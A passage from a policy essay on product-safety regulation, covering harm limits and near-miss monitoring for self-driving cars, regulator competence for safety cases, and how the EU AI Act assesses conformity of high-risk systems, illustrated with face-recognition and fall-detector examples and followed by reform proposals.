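Supporters can reply that harm also occurs before regulators act under every other kind of standard, often without anyone counting it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, for example, relied on crashes that had already happened, and no agreed limit existed that would have triggered action earlier. A limit on harm doesn't have to replace tests before sale. A regulator could require braking tests first, then allow a few hundred cars, and permit more as evidence accumulates. Rushby and colleagues' analysis of aircraft certification supports this kind of gradual expansion, although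 their argument relies on confidence that the software has no faults.

Regulators can also count near misses. If these are 20 times as common as serious events, the small fleet should average 20 a quarter at the limit and 40 at double the limit. An alarm set at 27 would go off falsely in about 8% of quarters for a fleet at the limit and miss a doubling in about 1%. Waymo acted on such evidence in its school-bus recall, since it knew of no collisions.

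Using near misses as an indicator of injuries works only if the two rise and fall together. Suppose a company counts every hard braking as a near miss and then changes the software to brake more gently. The count will fall, but the cars may hit more people. The regulator would have to check regularly that near misses still predicted injuries, which it can do only if some injuries occur. It also needs honest reports, which Cruise failed to provide.

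### Do these rules need more competent regulators?

Critics of goal-based rules argue that they demand too much of the people who enforce them. An official checking a prescribed process needs to understand only that process, but one judging a safety case may have to understand whatever method a company chooses and recognise a bad argument. Holloway and Johnson observe that this seems self-evident but that nobody should accept it without evidence.

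They proposed to start with a survey of aviation regulators in the US and Europe about their education, training and daily work. Small experiments would then test three hypotheses:

- Regulators know enough to assess whether a system complies with current standards.
- They don't know enough to compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.
- They don't know enough to judge an argument for safety that doesn't rely on compliance with current standards.

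Holloway and Johnson's paper is a plan and reports no results. They considered the first hypothesis almost certainly true in aviation, but thought it very unlikely that enough regulators would take part to test any of the hypotheses properly. The researchers would also have to invent a system realistic enough to be convincing but simple enough for the arguments about it to have a right answer. Only the second hypothesis might be testable with people other than regulators. They concluded that keeping the current approach would be wiser if goal-based standards would make oversight less effective in practice.

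The criticism applies mainly to safety cases. A technician with a track, a robot and a mannequin can run a braking test, although designing the test requires a good understanding of pedestrian crashes. Enforcing a limit on harm requires statisticians and access to the company's data. Process standards aren't easy to enforce well either, because judging whether a team did a required review well takes nearly as much expertise as assessing a safety case.

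The competence of approval authorities could become a problem under the UN regulation because countries that apply UN vehicle regulations generally accept each other's approvals. A manufacturer could take its safety case to the authority that asks the fewest questions, much as factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. The working group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for review, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

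## How the EU AI Act assesses conformity and what would change

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had not yet applied to any product. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as recruitment software and face recognition, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in products that already have EU safety laws (Annex I), such as medical devices and lifts, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement mainly to delays in the standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC had missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament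 Research, 2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

The delay also lets more products avoid assessment. A system put on the market before the Act's requirements apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private care home that installs a poor fall detector in November 2027 could still be using it in 2035 without anyone having assessed it under the Act.

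### Which products the Act assesses

| Product | Procedure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam-marking or credit-scoring software | AI Act: the provider assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition and other biometric systems | AI Act: the provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products in Annex I, Section A | The product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
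| Machinery | The Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles and aircraft | Their own approval laws | Depends on those laws |

Pedestrian braking falls in the last row. Almost none of the AI Act applies to it directly. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle-approval laws, but a carmaker can't use the Act's standards to get a car approved.

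In July 2026 the amendments moved machinery from the group that contains medical devices to the group that contains vehicles. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text published by a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Until machinery has its own AI standards or common specifications, AI in a machine gets a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation if it follows the standards or specifications cited under the AI Act. So if the accuracy standard sets no limit on errors, the maker of a factory robot that must detect nearby workers can rely on that standard too.

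For medical devices and the rest of Section A, the notified bodies that already assess the product may also assess its AI if an authority has checked their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendments let them submit one application for designation under both laws where the sector law allows it. The amendments also add a list of codes for the types of AI a body can assess, with separate entries for systems that process text, sound and images. This restriction is sensible because an expert in X-ray machines may not know how to test a language model.

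The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which determines whether much of the AI in these products is high-risk. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The provider of a fall detector might describe it as a convenience for night staff. It should still count as a safety component, because a resident could lie on the floor for hours if it failed, but the provider makes the initial classification.

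### What the presumption covers

Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, as far as a cited standard covers them. These are the requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data and accuracy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this paragraph of Article 40 hasn't changed.

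The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, covers Article 17 on quality management, which is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40 therefore gives those who follow the standard no presumption of conformity. The European Commission described the presumption just as narrowly in a standardisation request, tying it to Articles 9 to 15. However, a paragraph added in July 2026 mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together, and the Commission would have had little reason to cite EN 18286 if the citation had no effect. Authorities will probably accept the standard as evidence of a lawful quality management system, but it creates no presumption about accuracy under either reading.

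The added paragraph requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for joint standards that help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the law of its sector. A maker of medical devices could then write one risk analysis of a scanner instead of two.

Authorities can still challenge a system that benefits from the presumption, but the burden of proof shifts to them. Suppose the final accuracy standard requires providers to choose a metric, justify a target and test against it. A fall detector that reaches its provider's target of 70% would then follow the standard. An authority that considered 70% too low would have to show that it wasn't "appropriate", even though the provider had followed a document that the Commission had reviewed and cited.

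Article 41 gives the Commission an alternative. It can write common specifications itself, and these confer the same presumption. They are also harder to ignore than a standard, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission can use this power only if both of these conditions hold:

- It has requested a standard, and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, dealt inadequately with fundamental rights or didn't follow the request.
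- The Official Journal has cited no harmonised standard covering the requirements, and no citation is likely within a reasonable period.

For accuracy, the missed deadlines appear to satisfy the first condition. Because the accuracy draft is still in development, the second depends on how long a "reasonable period" is. If the Commission cites a weak accuracy standard in the Official Journal, it cannot replace it with a stricter specification unless it first withdraws the citation. If the Commission adopts a specification before citing a standard, it must repeal the specification once it cites a standard on the same requirements, so a looser limit could replace a strict one.

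### A face-recognition system goes through Article 43

Assuming data-protection law allows it, a provider might sell face recognition software to football clubs. Cameras at the stadium entrances would compare each of 40,000 spectators with photographs of 500 banned supporters, making 20 million comparisons per match. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, it would flag about 200 innocent people at every match. The provider could truthfully advertise that the software gives the right answer for 99.999% of pairs of strangers.

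The Act's one specific safeguard for such systems is in Article 14, which bars the club from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should protect most of the 200 people, though stewards may become careless after many false alarms, and the checks will lengthen the queue.

Article 43(1) determines who assesses the system before sale, and the answer depends on the standards:

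| Situation | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| The Official Journal has cited only EN 18286 | A notified body |
| It has cited standards for all the requirements, and the provider follows them in full | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| The same, but the provider uses its own method for accuracy | A notified body |
| The same, but the Commission cited the accuracy standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |

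EN 18286 alone is not enough for self-assessment, even if a provider has fully applied it and no other harmonised standard exists. Article 43 refers to standards used to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, which EN 18286 doesn't cover. To assess itself, the provider would need cited standards (or common specifications) for subjects including risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

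Self-assessment follows Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examines its own technical documentation to determine whether the system meets the requirements;
3. verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to see the software first.

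Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and it must carry out suitable tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can access the training and test data where necessary, and the trained model if all other means of verification have proved insufficient. It also audits the quality management system periodically. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment.

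Testing by a notified body is a much better check than internal control. A notified body that ran the software on its own photographs would soon find the 200 false matches, even if the documentation reported only the 99.999%. It would still have to decide whether 200 is too many, because neither the Act nor the draft standards set a numerical limit.

The law thus creates an awkward incentive. A notified body has to examine the football system as long as the accuracy standard is missing, but if the Commission cites a standard that lets the provider choose its own accuracy limit, the provider can also assess itself. This rule makes sense when a good, detailed standard leaves an outside assessor with less to judge, but not when the standard leaves the main judgement to the provider. The Commission could keep notified bodies involved in that part of the assessment by placing a restriction on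 the accuracy standard, without any change to the Act.

For the other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, whether or not it follows any standard. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

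### Who chooses the notified body, and for how long its verdict holds

The football system's provider may choose any suitably designated notified body, and would normally pay it. Before the reform, the factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors. The Act offers some protection by requiring a notified body to be independent of the provider and barring it from selling consultancy that would compromise its judgement. A notified body must also tell the others when it refuses a certificate, so a provider can't easily hide a rejection from the next one it approaches.

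The 2026 amendments change who arranges outside assessment for a small group of systems. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, generally becomes responsible for any required outside assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. This resembles the assignment of auditors in the Gujarat trial, but the provider still pays the notified body directly, and the amendments don't require random assignment or back-checks. The trial therefore gives only limited reason to expect the same improvement.

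For police, immigration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority (a national body that checks products after sale) takes the place of the notified body.

An assessment can also remain valid after the system changes. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the definition excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment. If the football company's first application describes retraining the model every three months, the company may not need a new assessment each time. This is convenient and often harmless, but the retrained version could have a higher false-match rate than the one that passed. The exclusion doesn't apply if the new version's performance falls outside what the provider had planned, but someone has to measure its performance to know that.

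### Checks after sale

Once the system is on the market, its provider must collect and analyse data on its performance and evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. This post-market monitoring works well for detecting deterioration. If a fall detector missed 5% of falls in testing but misses 30% in care homes, the data should reveal the difference. But a provider that designed the detector to miss 30% may see nothing wrong in the same data.

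The amendments weakened one part of this duty. The original Act required the Commission to adopt, by February 2026, binding rules with a template for monitoring plans, as the older text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* shows. By 2 September 2027, the Commission now only has to publish guidance that includes a template.

Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law, normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death. These reports will alert authorities to terrible individual cases but are a poor way to find a high miss rate. The detector described earlier misses 600 of the 2,000 falls a year among 1,000 residents. If one missed fall in 100 causes serious harm, it would produce six serious incidents a year, while a good detector that misses 100 falls would produce one. If the residents live in 20 care homes across several countries, each authority might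 receive one or two reports about the bad detector. None of them could calculate the miss rate without knowing how many falls it caught.

Market surveillance authorities can investigate more thoroughly. They have access to a provider's documentation and data sets, and to source code if other methods have proved insufficient. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, they can also buy products under a false identity and test them. Testing a fall detector this way would provide the kind of evidence that document-based assessments lack. However, it is difficult to choose which of the many products on the market to test.

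#### When a compliant system is dangerous

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still unsafe. If an authority finds that such a system presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk. The provider must then correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The authority informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified (European Commission, *Article 82*).

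Because the provider can't defend itself by pointing to a certificate or a standard, Article 82 is the Act's strongest protection against a weak standard, at least for the product under investigation. However, the EU's market surveillance rules define a product presenting a risk as one whose potential for harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" in relation to its intended purpose or foreseeable use. The authority would therefore still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the standard left open, though at least a public body would be deciding instead of the seller.

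The Future of Life Institute's *Article 82* notes that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities can have little experience with the article before then.

#### From a dangerous product to a better standard

Correcting one detector leaves the standard its maker followed unchanged. Any competitor that followed it keeps its presumption of conformity until someone investigates that competitor's product or changes the standard's status.

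A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard that doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's citation. This is the most direct remedy for a weak standard, and it affects everyone who relies on that standard. But the objector has to compare the standard with the law, and a standard that tells providers to determine an appropriate level of accuracy arguably satisfies Article 15.

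The Act also contains one automatic link between a dangerous product and the standard behind it, in Articles 79 and 81. The Commission must start the objection procedure itself, but only after this sequence of events:

1. An authority finds that a system doesn't comply, and the company doesn't correct it adequately in time.
2. The authority restricts or withdraws the system.
3. Another country's authority objects to the measure, or the Commission considers it contrary to EU law.
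4. The Commission concludes that the measure was justified and that a defect in the standard explains the non-compliance.

If the provider quickly fixes its product, the sequence stops at the first step and the standard stays as it is. Article 82 has no equivalent route to changing the standard, although the Commission may propose "other appropriate measures". An authority that finds a 30% miss rate can decide that the detector complies but is dangerous, and use Article 82. Or it can decide that 70% accuracy isn't appropriate, so the detector never complied, and record that the standard was at fault. The second finding is harder to defend against a provider that followed the standard, but is more likely to get the standard changed.

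### What it would take to change the system

Most proposals for making the Act's assessments depend more on results could start without an amendment to the Act:

| Proposal | Legal step | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sector profiles with numerical limits | New standards and probably a new Commission request | Committee members, then providers |
| Public benchmarks | None to create them; a standard or common specification to make them count | Public laboratories, then providers |
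| Safety arguments for notified bodies | None if voluntary; a delegated act to require them | Providers |
| Open drafting of standards | Conditions in the Commission's requests, or a new standardisation law | Standards bodies |
| Review of standards based on field data | Guidance for collecting the data; an amendment to make the review automatic | Providers, users and authorities |

#### Sector profiles

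A sector profile would leave the general standards in place and add a short document for one type of product, with a test method and limits. This is close to the layered framework that *Lost in Vagueness* proposed for robustness. For the football system, a profile might let the software flag at most five innocent people per match. With 20 million comparisons, that means a false-match rate of at most one in four million, which is 40 times stricter than the software's present rate. A club with a list of 5,000 people would need a rate of at most one in 40 million. A fixed limit per comparison would allow more innocent people to be flagged as the list grew. The profile would also need a limit on how many supporters on the list the system misses.

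CEN and CENELEC can write such a document on their own initiative, but it can give a presumption of conformity only if the Commission requested it. For products with their own safety laws, the new duty to request joint standards gives the Commission an obvious opportunity to make that request. Face recognition and recruitment software have no such sector law, so the Commission would have to make a separate request for them.

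Industry could find a profile burdensome or helpful. The organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed complained about costs and overlapping standards, and a profile adds another document. But it would also save a small company from having to set its own limit and defend it to an assessor. On the consumer side, ANEC has advocated "clear requirements", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a numerical limit is clearer than most requirements.

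The main danger is that a standard will set too lenient a limit. A committee with many company representatives might set the limit for missed falls at 25% because its members' products can all achieve that. An authority would then find it harder to challenge a 24% miss rate than it does now, when the only limit is the provider's own. Evidence from outside the committee, such as tests of products already on the market, would help to prevent this. The Commission could also help by setting limits itself through common specifications, provided that it did so before citing a weaker standard.

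#### Benchmarks

Article 15(2) already requires the Commission to work with metrology institutes (public laboratories that specialise in measurement) and others to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Tests of face recognition show that such benchmarks are feasible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has for years tested developers' algorithms on images it doesn't release, and it publishes their error rates.

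The immediate benefit of a benchmark would be to make the accuracy figures that providers must declare comparable. A benchmark doesn't set a pass mark or, by itself, give a presumption of conformity. Taxpayers would pay part of the cost, which is easier to justify for a product that many public bodies buy than for one that three companies make.

Keeping the test images secret makes it harder for developers to tune their products to them, but outsiders would also find it harder to notice if the collection were unrepresentative. The laboratory could at least publish the ages, skin tones and lighting conditions in the collection.

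#### Safety arguments for notified bodies

A provider can already give a notified body a safety case along with its technical documentation, and the notified body can demand evidence for any weak point. The Commission could make safety cases compulsory by updating the Act's list of required documentation, which it may do only where technical progress makes the update necessary for assessing compliance. It could also amend the assessment procedure in Annex VII.

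For the football system, the provider would have to argue that one false match in 100,000 comparisons is acceptable at a stadium entrance. Making that argument would reveal the 200 false matches, which a list of test results might not. But the reform would affect only the small share of systems that go to a notified body, unless the Commission also required the argument for internal control, where the provider would both write and judge it.

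Requiring a written argument also runs against the direction of the 2026 amendments, which let small and medium-sized companies submit simplified documentation on a standard form that notified bodies must accept. Companies worried about costs would probably object to writing a long argument as well. A one-page version that states the error limit, the reason for choosing it and the evidence that the product meets it would keep most of the benefit.

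#### Open drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Ombudsman have called for more transparency in the drafting of the standards. Under the AI Act, participants in standardisation should seek a balanced representation of interests, but they don't have to disclose their clients.

The Commission could make disclosure a condition of its standardisation requests, although CEN and CENELEC might refuse a request that threatened their business model. A binding rule would fit better in the law due to replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation. Disclosure would take fewer resources than the other proposals, but it would improve a standard only if someone used the information to challenge a weak clause. It therefore complements numerical limits but can't replace them.

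#### Field data

Authorities could learn much more if they counted ordinary failures as well as serious incidents. Suppose a provider states that its fall detector misses at most 10% of falls. In a care home with 100 residents who each fall twice a year, that means at most about 20 misses a year. If the detector actually misses 30%, there will be about 60, which would almost never happen by chance at a true rate of 10%. A single home can therefore find the problem within a year by comparing the alarms with its accident book. Those 60 misses would lead to less than one serious incident on average, so the reports that the Act requires might not reveal the problem.

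The comparison would miss falls that neither the detector nor the staff notice, which makes the detector look better than it is. Care homes would also need to record falls consistently, and their staff have little time. But most of the necessary information already exists, and the Commission could ask for it in the monitoring template due in September 2027. Providers could ignore guidance, so requiring them to report this information would probably mean amending the Act, perhaps to restore the binding template that the EU dropped in July 2026.

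A further amendment could connect these data to the presumption of conformity. When reporting its results, each provider would name the standards it had followed. If several products that followed the same standard proved dangerous, or if an authority used Article 82 against one of them, the Commission would have to review the standard's citation. It could then restrict the standard for that type of product until the committee had fixed it. For a biometric system, a restriction would again require a notified body to take part in the assessment.

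Providers could fairly object that a company might lose part of its presumption of conformity because its competitors applied a good standard badly. The Commission would therefore have to examine why the products failed before it restricted anything, and would need data from companies that followed the standard successfully. Companies with low miss rates would have good reason to supply that data.
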